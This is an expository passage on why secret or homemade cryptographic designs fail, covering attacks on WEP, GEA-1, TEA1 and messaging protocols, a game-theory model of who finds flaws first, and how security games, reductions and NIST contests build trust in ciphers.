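There are only 2^24 IVs, about 16.8 million. In *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner calculated that a busy access point sending 1,500-byte packets at five megabits a second would use them all in less than half a day. After that it has to repeat IVs, and with them keystreams, until someone changes the key. The key could go unchanged for months, because every user has to enter a new one by hand. The network cards they examined were worse, because they reset the IV to zero whenever someone plugged them into a laptop and then counted upwards, so they reused the low numbers often. A device could use the same IV for every packet and still comply with the standard.

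Choosing IVs at random brings the first repeat much sooner. Among n packets there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2^24 of matching, so the probability that no pair matches is about e^(−n²/2^25). It falls to one half when n is 1.18 times the square root of 2^24, or about 4,800 packets, which the busy access point would send in 12 seconds. After 10,000 packets, the probability of a repeat is about 95 percent.

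An eavesdropper can spot a repeated IV immediately because IVs are public. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the keystream, as it did with the repeated word KEY, so if he knows one message he can read the other. He can supply a known message by emailing the victim and waiting for the email to cross the wireless link. In some configurations, one access point that Borisov and colleagues tested made this easier by broadcasting the same packets in both encrypted and unencrypted form.

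An eavesdropper who knows a packet's plaintext can also recover the keystream for its IV and read any later packet that uses the same IV. A table of keystreams for every possible IV would take up about 24 gigabytes. With it, he could read everything on the network without finding the key, so a 104-bit key would protect the traffic no better than a 40-bit one.

### A checksum that an attacker can correct

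Engineers use CRC-32 to catch accidental errors, such as bits flipped by radio noise. It does this well, but it is linear, so the checksum bits that change depend only on which message bits are flipped. Someone who flips bits in a message can therefore work out how the checksum will change without knowing the rest of the message. Borisov and colleagues wrote this linearity as c(M XOR D) = c(M) XOR c(D), where M is the message, D marks the bits to flip and c is the checksum.

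The attack is easier to follow with a simpler linear checksum, the XOR of all the bytes in the message. In the table below, the sender encrypts "A1" and the attacker wants the receiver to see "A9". The hexadecimal codes for 1 and 9 are 31 and 39, and their XOR is 08.

| | First character | Second character | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 41 (A) | 31 (1) | 70 |
| Keystream | 5C | A7 | 0E |
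| Ciphertext | 1D | 96 | 7E |
| Attacker's change | 00 | 08 | 08 |
| Altered ciphertext | 1D | 9E | 76 |
| Text after decryption | 41 (A) | 39 (9) | 78 |

The XOR of 41 and 39 is 78, so the receiver accepts the altered message. The attacker never needed the keystream. He had to know that the second character was a 1, but in a longer packet he could have altered that character without knowing the rest of the message. CRC-32 involves more arithmetic but fails in the same way.

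Borisov and colleagues used this to make the access point decrypt packets for them. Every packet carries a destination address, which an attacker can often guess. He intercepts an encrypted packet, changes the address to that of his own machine on the internet, corrects the checksum and sends the packet on. The access point holds the key, so it decrypts the packet and forwards it to him.

They described another method that does not require the attacker to have a machine on the internet. Most internet traffic contains a further checksum, and the receiving computer sends an acknowledgement only if that checksum is correct. The attacker flips two bits that are 16 places apart and watches for the acknowledgement, which he can recognise by its length. The acknowledgement arrives only if the two bits were different, so each attempt reveals one bit of information about the message.

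The checksum also used no secret, so anyone who knew a keystream could write a new message, add a valid checksum and encrypt it. WEP's login procedure exposed keystreams. The access point sent a device 128 random bytes unencrypted, and the device proved that it had the key by returning them encrypted. An eavesdropper who recorded both messages could XOR them to recover the keystream. Because receivers had to accept old IVs, the eavesdropper could then reuse that keystream to answer any later challenge and log in.

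A message authentication code, which is a checksum that depends on a secret key, would have prevented these forgeries. Such codes were already standard in 2001, and Borisov and colleagues cited warnings about using CRCs for this purpose that went back to 1985. They thought cryptographers would almost surely have caught many of WEP's flaws if they had examined it before it became a standard. But the document cost hundreds of dollars, and nobody had specifically invited cryptographers to review it. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's timeline, the first weaknesses were published in March 2000, about three years after the standard came out.

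### Recovering the key

These attacks did not reveal the secret key, and they would have worked with any stream cipher in place of RC4. Fluhrer and colleagues found a way to recover the key by exploiting a weakness in how RC4 starts up.

RC4 begins with the numbers from 0 to 255 in order and shuffles them with a series of swaps. Each swap depends on the next byte of the key. WEP puts the IV at the start of the key, so an eavesdropper knows the first three bytes of the key for every packet and can follow the first three swaps. After certain IVs, the first byte of the keystream is likely to reveal the next, secret byte of the key. For the first secret byte, these IVs include all those made up of 3, 255 and any third number.

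For each packet with such an IV, the eavesdropper calculates the key byte implied by the first keystream byte. The result is right about 5 percent of the time and more or less random otherwise. Over 60 packets, the right value should turn up about three times, while any particular wrong value should turn up about 0.2 times on average. Once he has the first secret byte, he can follow one more swap and look for the second byte using IVs that begin 4, 255.

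The attacker also needs the first keystream byte of each packet, which he can work out if he knows the first byte of the message. On Wi-Fi that byte was nearly always the same. If a card counted through the IVs with the first byte changing fastest, a suitable IV for a given key byte came up once every 65,536 packets, so collecting 60 took about four million packets. If the card counted in the opposite order, the attacker needed only about one million. A longer key hardly helps, because the attacker finds it one byte at a time.

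Fluhrer and colleagues had not tried their attack on a real network. Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin did, in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP*, with a $100 wireless card and the network administrator's permission. They recovered a full 128-bit key (104 secret bits and the IV) within a week of deciding to look at the problem, including the wait for the card. The basic attack needed between five and six million packets, which they could collect in a few hours. Improvements cut this to about one million. One improvement relied on people choosing memorable passwords, which the cards used directly as keys, so the program tried letters and digits first.

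Later attacks needed far less traffic. The Register (2007) reported that in 2004 a hacker known as KoreK had cut the number of packets needed to hundreds of thousands. *Breaking 104 bit WEP in less than 60 seconds* (Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin, 2007) describes an attack that needs fewer than 40,000 packets for an even chance of success, and The Register gave a figure of 85,000 for a 95 percent chance. The attacker generates this traffic by sending recorded packets back into the network, and a desktop computer can easily do the calculation. *Smashing WEP in A Passive Attack* reports an attack of the same kind that has an even chance of success with 22,500 packets.

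RC4 also protected web traffic at the time, through a protocol called SSL, but the 2001 attack did not work there. SSL hashes the key and the public value before passing them to RC4, so an eavesdropper cannot learn anything useful about the key from the public value. It also continues one keystream across packets instead of starting a new one for each. Stubblefield and colleagues concluded that RC4 could be used securely, but that designers without a strong grounding in cryptography might not know how.

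RC4 was, however, weaker than the word "sound" suggests. By 2001 analysts could tell its output from random data, and in 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, prohibited it in TLS, SSL's successor. A better cipher would have defeated the key-recovery attack on WEP, but WEP would still have repeated keystreams and accepted forged packets.

### Accepted parts in new protocols

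A cipher's record of surviving attack applies only when the cipher is used under stated conditions. A stream cipher needs a key that the attacker cannot partly see or predict, and it must not produce the same keystream twice. It also doesn't protect messages from being altered, so a protocol needs another way to prevent that. WEP, which used the stream cipher RC4, broke both conditions and relied on an unsuitable checksum to protect against alteration. RC4's record was therefore little evidence of WEP's security. A protocol's security also depends on how its parts fit together, which is untested until someone attacks the complete protocol.

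More recent designers have had better primitives to work with. Telegram, a messaging service, protects the link between its apps and its servers with its own protocol, MTProto, which uses standard primitives such as AES and the hash function SHA-256. *Four Attacks and a Proof for Telegram* (Albrecht, Mareková, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone in control of the network could change the order in which a user's messages reached the server. It also showed that three official apps leaked information about messages through small differences in timing. The leak was much harder to exploit because an attacker also needed some other secret values. The paper describes a further attack on Telegram's servers meant to recover those values.

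The same researchers proved that a slightly modified version of MTProto's message encryption is secure. That is better evidence than most homemade protocols get, and it suggests that such designs are not always hopeless. But the proof relies on previously unstudied assumptions about the primitives, and it does not cover the exact protocol Telegram ran. The researchers had to modify that protocol because two of their attacks worked on it.

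Threema, a Swiss messaging app, used a respected cryptographic library called NaCl. *Three Lessons From Threema* (Paterson, Scarlata and Truong, 2023) described seven attacks on the app. In one, an attacker could use material from one part of the protocol to impersonate a user in another, because the two parts did not keep their keys properly separate. Another recovered a user's private key from the sizes of encrypted backups. Threema compressed the data before encrypting it, and repetitive data compresses better, so the size revealed whether a guess planted by the attacker matched the key. Neither of these attacks required breaking anything in NaCl. Threema replied that the attacks had little practical importance and that it had already introduced a new protocol.

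WeChat's developers started from a complete protocol and changed it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had to reverse-engineer the app's encryption, MMTLS, before they could study what data is sent by the small programs that run inside WeChat, whose monthly users they put at almost one billion. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified MMTLS as a modified version of TLS 1.3 in *Should We Chat, Too?* (2024) and found that many of the modifications weakened it. For example, MMTLS generated IVs predictably and lacked forward secrecy, which stops someone who steals a long-term key from reading traffic recorded earlier. Citizen Lab could not defeat the encryption completely. It tested two Android versions from 2022 with an account registered to an American phone number, so users in China may have had different protection.

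### How often homemade protocols fail

Individual cases like these overstate the failure rate if researchers mostly publish when they find a flaw. Citizen Lab's *WireWatch* (2025), a study with researchers at Princeton, comes closer to a proper count. The researchers built a tool that detects non-standard encryption in the traffic of Android apps. CyberInsider reports a sample of 882 apps from Google Play and 817 from the Mi Store, run by the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. Proprietary encryption was used by 47.6 percent of the Mi Store apps (about 389) and 3.5 percent of the Google Play apps (about 31).

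The researchers then reverse-engineered the nine most popular of these systems and found that an eavesdropper could decrypt traffic from eight. Lawfare mentions one fault, a secret key written into the app itself. Anyone with a copy of the app can find such a key, which makes the choice of cipher irrelevant. The researchers chose the nine for their popularity, so the result is hard to attribute to selective reporting. But nine is a small sample, and popular apps in one country's market may share engineers and habits. These systems were secret as well as homemade, like A5/1, CSS and Crypto-1, so we cannot tell from them how much the secrecy contributed to the weaknesses.

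Using a standard library avoids most of these faults, but the libraries have faults of their own. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) collected the recorded vulnerabilities of eight widely used open-source libraries. The published version, *Cryptography in the Wild* (2024), attributed 27.5 percent of the vulnerabilities to errors in cryptographic design or implementation, and another 19.4 percent to side channels, where a program leaks secrets through its timing or another physical trace. In the libraries written in C and C++, where programmers must manage memory themselves, memory errors caused or worsened 48.4 percent of the vulnerabilities.

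The study did not compare the libraries with homemade cryptography, despite the title of its 2021 version, so it cannot show how much safer the libraries are. Its findings fit Bellovin's view that most programmers would do no better on their own, since many of the flaws in expert code are ordinary programming errors. More than a third of the vulnerabilities were in the SSL and TLS code, which assembles the primitives into a protocol.

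## Why private designs failed

These designs could have failed for several reasons. The designers may have been inexperienced or had no outside reviewers. Cheap hardware may have left no room for a strong cipher. Or someone may have weakened the design on purpose and relied on secrecy to hide the weakness. Each cause should lead to different faults. Inexperienced designers make mistakes that textbooks warn about, while a tight budget leads to faults that would have cost money to fix. If nobody reviewed a design, a competent outsider should find its faults soon after seeing it. A deliberately weakened cipher should be about as weak as intended but otherwise sound.

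### Inexperience and cost

Inexperience may explain the failures of Zimmermann's college cipher, the app that carried its own secret key, and WEP, whose designers overlooked old warnings against using a CRC to stop forgery. It does not explain the weakness of GEA-1, a cipher for mobile internet traffic. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had its Security Algorithms Group of Experts, whose members were cryptographers, design GEA-1 in 1998. Six organisations spent 429 working days on it, according to *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021).

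Cost partly shaped Crypto-1, because a strong cipher might not have fitted on such a cheap chip. But the designers could have avoided its worst faults without spending more. Connecting the filter function to irregularly spaced cells takes no more gates than connecting it to every second one, and leaving out the circuit that reset the random number generator would have made the chip cheaper. Moving A5/1's clocking bits would also have added no cost. Cheap hardware explains why these ciphers had short keys and registers, but not why attackers could break them with so much less work than trying every key.

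### GEA-1

GEA-1 encrypted traffic on GPRS, the service that gave many people their first internet connection on a phone. Beierle and colleagues got the design from an anonymous source and confirmed it by testing commercial phones.

The cipher has three linear feedback shift registers, A, B and C, with 31, 32 and 33 cells. It first scrambles the 64-bit key with public values to make a 64-bit seed, then feeds the seed into each register, starting at a different place in the seed for each one. To produce a bit of keystream, it passes seven cells from each register through a nonlinear function and XORs the three results.

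In GEA-1, the 64-bit seed can put registers A and C into only 2^40 joint states, although they have 64 cells between them and should reach close to 2^64. The cipher loads the registers linearly, so each cell holds an XOR of certain seed bits, and some changes to the seed cancel out and leave a register unchanged. Any single register will have such changes, because a 64-bit seed has to fit into about half as many cells. But nearly all the changes that leave A unchanged should affect C. Instead, 2^24 different seeds produce each reachable joint state of A and C, which removes 24 of the 64 bits.

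An attacker who knows 65 bits of keystream can use this as follows:

1. He runs register B from each of its 2^32 starting states and stores the outputs in a sorted table of 44.5 gibibytes. He needs to do this only once.
2. He runs A and C from each of their 2^40 joint states and XORs their output with the known keystream. What remains is the output that B must have produced.
3. He looks that output up in the table. A match gives him the seed, and he runs the scrambling backwards to get the key.

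Beierle and colleagues recovered the seed in an average of 25 minutes on a cluster of four server processors. The known keystream is easy to get because internet packet headers are predictable.

To test whether the flaw could be an accident, researchers generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as A and C and loaded them in the same way. The largest loss was nine bits, which occurred in only five pairs. Each additional bit of loss was roughly four times rarer. If that pattern continued, a loss of 24 bits would occur in about one in 200 trillion pairs.

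The documents suggest but do not prove that the weakness was deliberate. ETSI's requirements stated that the cipher should be "generally exportable". In 1998 France dropped the authorisation requirement for using and importing ciphers that could be searched in no more than 2^40 trials, but this exemption did not cover export. Neither document mentions an order for a 40-bit cipher. The case rests on the match between the cipher's 40-bit strength and the French limit, and on how unlikely the flaw is to have arisen by chance. Amzaleg and Dinur (2022), in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, also presume that the designers deliberately hid the weakness.

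GEA-1 remained a danger after operators had stopped using it. ETSI banned it from phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues tested six models released between 2016 and 2018, including the iPhone 8 and the Samsung Galaxy S9, and all six still supported it. On some networks, an attacker could exploit this support, as with A5/2, to recover a key that a stronger cipher had also used.

### TEA1

TEA1 is one of four ciphers that ETSI's experts designed in the 1990s for TETRA, a radio standard used by police, emergency services, and operators of pipelines, railways and power grids. Only manufacturers and others who signed a non-disclosure agreement could see the ciphers. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted three of them from a Motorola radio and, in *All cops are broadcasting*, described TEA1 as deliberately weakened. An official also confirmed that the weakness was deliberate.

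TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but uses it only to fill a 32-bit register. The code, which Crypto Museum reproduces, combines each of the key's ten bytes in turn with the contents of the register, replaces the result using a lookup table, and shifts the new byte into the register, pushing an old one out. All ten bytes affect the outcome, but the register can hold only 2^32 different values, about 4.3 billion. An ordinary laptop can try them all in less than a minute.

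Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, agreed in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the reduction in key strength was a condition of export. He said ETSI would have preferred a stronger key, but he would not call the reduction a backdoor. Some of the experts who designed the cipher worked for governments. According to Murgatroyd, even ETSI's own TETRA project did not learn of the reduction until it received the finished software. An ETSI spokeswoman said the manufacturers knew and could have advised their customers. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* blames intelligence agencies that wanted to eavesdrop easily. That is compatible with Murgatroyd's account, since governments restricted exports of strong ciphers partly to keep foreign traffic readable. ETSI (2023) stated that it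 had specified TETRA's security together with national security agencies.

Murgatroyd's view that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier is hard to believe. By 1999 people were finding CSS keys by trying all 2^40 possibilities, 256 times as many as a 32-bit key has. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in under three days. At that rate, it would have found a 32-bit key in a fraction of a second.

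Outside review would probably not have produced a stronger TEA1, because the export rules would still have applied. But pipeline and railway operators would have learned from it that they needed a second layer of encryption. Secrecy hid the weakness from these operators, while foreign intelligence services may have known about it, since Meijer and colleagues think they probably already had the specification.

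### How much export limits explain

An export limit caps the strength of a cipher. If an attack takes about as much work as the cap allows, the cap explains the weakness, but if it takes far less, the designers also made mistakes. The table applies this test to four ciphers.

| Cipher | Nominal key | Possible keys in practice | Work in a published attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 2^32 | 2^32 |
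| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 2^40 in effect | 2^40 |
| CSS | 40 bits | 2^40 | 2^16 |
| A5/1 | 64 bits | 2^54 | About 2^48 once, then about a second per call |

Against these attacks, TEA1 and GEA-1 are only as weak as their limits required. CSS is weaker than its limit required. Export rules explain its 40-bit key, but the attack on its two separate registers takes 2^24 (about 16.8 million) times less work than a search through the keys. It is hard to see why a government would have asked for this extra weakness when the rules already allowed 40-bit keys, so it is more likely that the designers did not notice it.

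Governments seem to have influenced the key length of A5/1. Jan Arild Audestad, a Norwegian engineer who worked on the GSM standard, told the newspaper *Aftenposten* in 2014 that the original proposal was for 128 bits. He recalled that the British pressed for 48, the West Germans wanted more because of East German spying, and the two sides compromised on 54. He was speaking about thirty years after the events, but his account matches the ten key bits that were always zero. The short key does not explain the attack that Biryukov and colleagues published, because they searched for the contents of the registers instead of the key. Their attack would have worked just as well with all 64 key bits in use.

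Export policy did more harm through A5/2, because breaking it also exposed traffic that phones had encrypted with stronger ciphers.

ETSI's designers had more freedom with GEA-2, which they produced about a year after GEA-1, when export rules had eased. Beierle and colleagues found no comparable flaw in how it loads its registers, but they still found an attack that takes about 2^45 steps, well below the 2^64 expected from its key length. This attack is much less practical than the one on GEA-1. It requires 1,600 bytes of known keystream, and the cluster that broke GEA-1 in 25 minutes would have needed about four months. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reported that ETSI had nevertheless decided phones should stop supporting GEA-2 too.

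### Secret work that held up

A cipher designed in secret can still be strong, as Skipjack was. The NSA designed it in the 1980s and kept it classified. It was meant for Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls while giving the US government a way to recover the keys. Skipjack has an 80-bit key and scrambles each block of text in 32 rounds. After the NSA declassified it in June 1998, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on a 31-round version that was only slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published an attack on all 32 rounds that is faster than trying every key, so the cipher has been as strong as its key length allows. However, one round is a thin margin, and an 80-bit key is too short today.

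The NSA designed a sound cipher for Clipper, Skipjack, but put it in a protocol with an elementary weakness. The chip sent an extra field with each call so that the government could recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum protected this field. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until one passed the checksum, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use Skipjack without giving the government access.

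IBM designed DES in the early 1970s with help from the NSA. The algorithm was public, but the reasons for some of its details were not. Outsiders were especially suspicious of the S-boxes, lookup tables that replace one group of bits with another. The suspicion eased after 1990, when Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference spreads through the cipher. The method broke several other ciphers easily. Against DES it needed 2^47 chosen messages, too many to be practical. It worked much better when the researchers replaced the S-boxes with random ones.

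Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussing the matter with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. The private work had made DES stronger, but for about fifteen years outsiders suspected that it had made DES weaker.

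Critics of DES were right to worry about the length of its key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that a $20 million machine could search all 2^56 keys in about a day. A US Senate inquiry reported the next year that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough. DES was therefore hardened but left with a short key, and public critics identified that weakness more than twenty years before someone built a machine to search the keys.

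The designers of Skipjack and DES had colleagues who broke ciphers professionally and knew about attacks that were not in any textbook. These colleagues could find weaknesses in time for the designers to fix them before deployment. Brian Snow's remark to Zimmermann suggests how rare this was in commercial cryptography. ETSI also had an evaluation team, which concluded that GEA-1 was adequately secure, but the team had accepted an export limit on the cipher's strength and was not trying to show that the limit was too low.

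Customers have no good way to tell a strong secret cipher from a weak one. TEA3, the TETRA cipher for public safety users outside Europe, contains an odd S-box that made Meijer and colleagues suspicious. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who told him it did not weaken the cipher. The interviewer replied that they would say so whether or not it was true. Gregor Leander, who had helped analyse GEA-1, then examined the S-box. He thought it was very poorly designed but could not find a way to exploit it. The government's assurance may have been right, but outsiders had little reason to rely on it until someone independent had examined the S-box.

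### Why the failure rate is uncertain

People hear about secret ciphers mainly when someone breaks them. If nobody has extracted a cipher from its chip, there is no evidence about its strength, and a researcher who spends months on one without finding a flaw may have nothing to publish. The well-known cases therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate. If, hypothetically, companies had deployed 100 secret ciphers, and researchers had examined 20 and broken 18, the share of breakable ciphers could be anywhere from 18 to 98 percent, depending on the other 80.

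Researchers also choose targets they can access. Meijer and colleagues avoided radios that seemed to have the ciphers built into the hardware, because extracting them would have taken much longer. If companies that protect their chips well also design better ciphers, the known cases make secret ciphers look worse than they are. The known cases are also biased in the other direction, because an intelligence agency that breaks a cipher has every reason to keep quiet.

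Some evidence avoids part of this problem. Meijer and colleagues obtained TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 because they were available for the same family of radios, before anyone outside knew which were weak. All three were secret and had 80-bit keys. In *Zero Day*'s account, TEA1 was broken within a minute, TEA3 had the odd S-box, and Murgatroyd knew of no problem with TEA2. According to Murgatroyd, TEA1 and TEA3 were both ordinary ETSI ciphers. They differed in which customers were allowed to buy them, and TEA1, the one for general export, had the shortened key. Three ciphers are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that secrecy alone did not determine strength.

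The *WireWatch* study largely avoids the problem too, and eight of the nine systems it examined failed. Their developers were app companies, not committees of cryptographers. The contrast with TETRA fits the idea that the skill of the people checking a design matters, though the samples differ in many other ways.

### A model of who finds the flaw first

Even if secret and public systems had equally many flaws, secrecy could affect who finds them. Park and Park (2026) use game theory to analyse this in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. They found no earlier rigorous study of the question, theoretical or empirical. Empirical study is hard because nobody can observe how an open system would have fared if it had been closed.

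In their model, good searchers report the flaws they find so that someone can fix them. Bad searchers exploit or sell them, and usually gain more from a find. An open system costs nothing to examine, while a closed one has a cost, k. This covers more than obtaining the design. A company that threatens to sue researchers also makes its system more closed. Each searcher chooses one system, and the first to find a flaw there wins it. If n searchers choose the same system, the probability that searcher i wins is

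p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + w(s_2) + … + w(s_n)),

where s_i is the searcher's skill and w is a function that gives more weight to greater skill. With equal skill, everyone has a chance of 1/n. A searcher's expected payoff is the value of a find times the probability of winning, minus the cost of examining the system.

Park and Park look for equilibria, in which no searcher could do better by switching. In an illustration with invented numbers, there is one open system and one closed system that costs 3 to examine. Five good searchers value a find at 2, one bad searcher values it at 10, and all six are equally skilled.

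| Searcher | Expected payoff from the open system | Expected payoff from the closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Bad searcher | 10 × 1/6 = 1.67, competing with five others | 10 × 1 − 3 = 7, alone |
| Each good searcher | 2 × 1/5 = 0.40, competing with four others | 2 × 1/2 − 3 = −2, competing with the bad searcher |

The bad searcher searches the closed system and the good ones search the open system. None of them would gain by switching. A good searcher would lose money on the closed system even without competition, since finding the flaw is worth 2 and searching costs 3. So the bad searcher is certain to find the flaw in the closed system, and a good searcher is certain to find the flaw in the open system.

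If the owner of the closed system removed the cost of searching it, three searchers would settle on each system, and the bad searcher would have only one chance in three of winning the system he chose. If the owner instead raised the cost to 9, the bad searcher would expect 10 − 9 = 1 from the closed system, less than the 1.67 he could get from the open one, so he would stay away and nobody would examine the closed system. Secrecy therefore works in the model if it raises the cost enough to deter the keenest attacker.

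Park and Park prove a general version of the result. With two searchers, a flaw found in the closed system is more likely to have been found by a bad searcher than one found in the open system, if a find is worth at least 2k to bad searchers. This condition ensures that bad searchers do not all prefer the open system. If both searchers chose the open system, the less skilled one would win less than half the time, so if he is bad, he would do better to spend k and search the closed system alone.

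The result is stronger with many searchers and systems. Any open system is then more likely than any closed one to have its flaw found first by a good searcher, and less likely to have it found first by a bad one. This requires enough searchers that nearly every system attracts at least one. Assuming that a fifth of searchers are bad, Park and Park cautiously estimate that between 6 and 4,303 searchers would be enough, depending on the case. The largest figure applies when good and bad searchers gain almost equally from finding a flaw, skill matters a great deal, and the closed system takes a lot of effort to examine.

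The result also requires that at least some good searchers can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone faces even a small cost, the proof no longer holds in general, although Park and Park expect the conclusion to survive under realistic conditions. The model also assumes that good and bad searchers are equally skilled and face the same costs. Meijer and colleagues argue that the costs were unequal for TETRA, because ETSI's legal restrictions hindered academics more than criminals or spies willing to steal the specification. That would make secrecy worse than the model implies. But a state agency may be far more skilled than any volunteer, and could then win the contest for an open system as well.

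The model doesn't cover how many flaws a design starts with, or whether the owner fixes a flaw that a good searcher reports. It can explain why bad searchers could learn about weaknesses in A5/1 or TEA1 first, but it isn't evidence that they did. One published observation fits the model. Outsiders could have found one of the most serious TETRA flaws from the public part of the standard alone, yet nobody had published it in more than twenty years. Meijer and colleagues, who pointed this out, suspect that keeping the ciphers secret discouraged people from studying the rest of the standard.

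### Weighing the explanations

The best-supported explanation for the faults in CSS, Crypto-1 and WEP, and for much of the weakness in A5/1, is that no capable, independent attackers tested the designs before release. Outsiders found these faults with modest resources, and designers could have avoided many of them with little effort. Inexperience contributed, but it matters most when nobody else checks the work. Skipjack and DES suggest that skilled people inside an organisation can do much of this checking, as long as they are free to say that a design is too weak.

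TEA1 failed because it was deliberately weakened, and GEA-1 very probably did too. More skill would not have helped, because the designers were working to a limit on strength. Secrecy played a different part in these cases by keeping customers from learning about a weakness the designers already knew about. A company can deal with honest mistakes by hiring better reviewers, but reviewers cannot protect customers from a deliberate weakness if they answer to the people who ordered it.

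## How a cryptographic building block earns trust

TEA1's customers had to take its strength on trust. AES comes with evidence that anyone can examine: a precise claim about what an attacker cannot do, a long public record of attempts to refute that claim, and known conditions of use. A component with all three is a vetted building block.

### Security games

"Secure" is too vague a claim to refute, so cryptographers define it with a security game, a formal contest that sets out what an attacker may do and what counts as winning. A player called the challenger holds the secrets. The usual minimum for encryption is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA, and the game goes as follows:

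1. The challenger picks a random key, tosses a coin, and keeps both secret.
2. The attacker sends any messages he likes and receives their encryptions.
3. He submits two different messages of the same length. The challenger encrypts the first if the coin came up heads and the second if it came up tails, and returns the ciphertext.
4. He may ask for more encryptions, including encryptions of those same two messages.
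5. He guesses which of the two messages the challenger encrypted.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between his probability of winning and 1/2. The cipher meets the definition if no attacker with a stated amount of computing power has more than a negligible advantage.

If a cipher always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can win this game every time without learning anything about the key. He asks for the encryption of one message in step 2, submits that message with another in step 3, and checks whether the ciphertext he gets back matches the first. Practical encryption therefore mixes in a fresh value for each message, as WEP tried to do with its IV. Letting the attacker choose messages is realistic, since an eavesdropper on a WEP network could do it by sending the victim an email.

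IND-CPA does not cover altered messages, such as those that got past WEP's checksum, but other games do. In IND-CCA, the attacker may also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one he has to identify. In a forgery game, the attacker wins by producing a valid message that the challenger never approved.

### What a reduction proves

For some designs, cryptographers can prove that anyone who wins the game could also solve a problem believed to be hard. Such a proof is called a reduction. Take a stream cipher that encrypts a single message, and assume that nobody can tell its keystream from random bits. Now suppose that an attacker wins the game 60 percent of the time. Given a string that is either keystream or random, an analyst can use him to find out which:

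1. The analyst plays the challenger, tosses the coin, and XORs the selected message with the string.
2. If the string is random, the ciphertext is random too and tells the attacker nothing, so he is right 50 percent of the time.
3. If the string is keystream, he is playing the real game and is right 60 percent of the time.
4. The analyst answers "keystream" whenever the attacker is right. She gives that answer 60 percent of the time for keystream and 50 percent for random strings.

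She can now tell the two apart better than by guessing, which contradicts the assumption. If the assumption holds, this attacker cannot exist.

A reduction is only as good as its assumption. HAWK, a digital signature scheme first published in 2022, came with a proof that forging a signature would solve a new problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The solver is given short vectors from the lattice and has to produce a fresh one. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) recount in *HAWK* that other researchers found a symmetry of the lattice that turns a given vector into another short one, which breaks the assumption that the problem is hard. HAWK's designers changed the definition so that such vectors no longer counted as fresh. Pulles, one of the designers, noted in his slides that the problem has an easy answer at HAWK's actual key sizes, and that avoiding this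 would take larger keys. He still thought the reduction showed that the design was sound.

No reduction of this kind supports AES. Confidence in it comes from the failure of attacks.

### Parameters, margins and test vectors

A security claim has to apply to fixed parameters, such as a key length and a number of rounds. Otherwise designers could answer every attack by saying they meant a larger version.

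The security margin is the distance between the best known attack and the full design. AES-128 applies the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times, and the standard way to measure its margin is to attack versions with fewer rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds at about 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 steps. The remaining three rounds are the margin, compared with only one for the cipher Skipjack.

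Programmers use test vectors, which are sample inputs paired with their correct outputs, to check that their code follows the specification. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes writing a slow, readable version of a new scheme first, generating test vectors from it, and checking that the fast version reproduces them. This check catches coding errors, but it doesn't detect weaknesses in the design.

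### NIST's open contests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses many of its cryptographic standards by public contest. Teams submit complete specifications, anyone may attack them, and NIST eliminates candidates over several rounds. In the post-quantum contest, NIST is looking for public-key schemes that would resist quantum computers, which could break most of the public-key schemes now in use.

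| Contest | Entries | Left after round 1 | Left after round 2 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (block cipher), 1997–2000 | 15 | 5 | No further elimination round | 1 |
| SHA-3 (hash function), 2008–2012 | 51 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Lightweight encryption, 2019–2023 | 56 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| Post-quantum, from 2016 | 68 | 31 | 16 | 5 |

These totals add the winners to the losing entries that Fluri and colleagues list. The post-quantum figures differ from NIST's own because they count schemes separately even if their teams later merged them. NIST chose four post-quantum schemes in 2022, and *Ending of the 4th Round* (Moody, 2025) announced a fifth, HQC.

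Fluri and colleagues' lists also give a rough failure rate for designs by experts. Of the 190 entries in the table, 51 (about 27 percent) have a known practical attack. NIST had eliminated nearly all of these by the end of the second round. The true share of breakable designs is probably higher, because analysts tend to lose interest in a scheme once NIST has eliminated it. The figure also leaves out theoretical breaks. More than a quarter of the designs failed even though most of the teams knew the field well and expected rivals to attack their work, so a designer's expertise is a poor reason to trust a new design.

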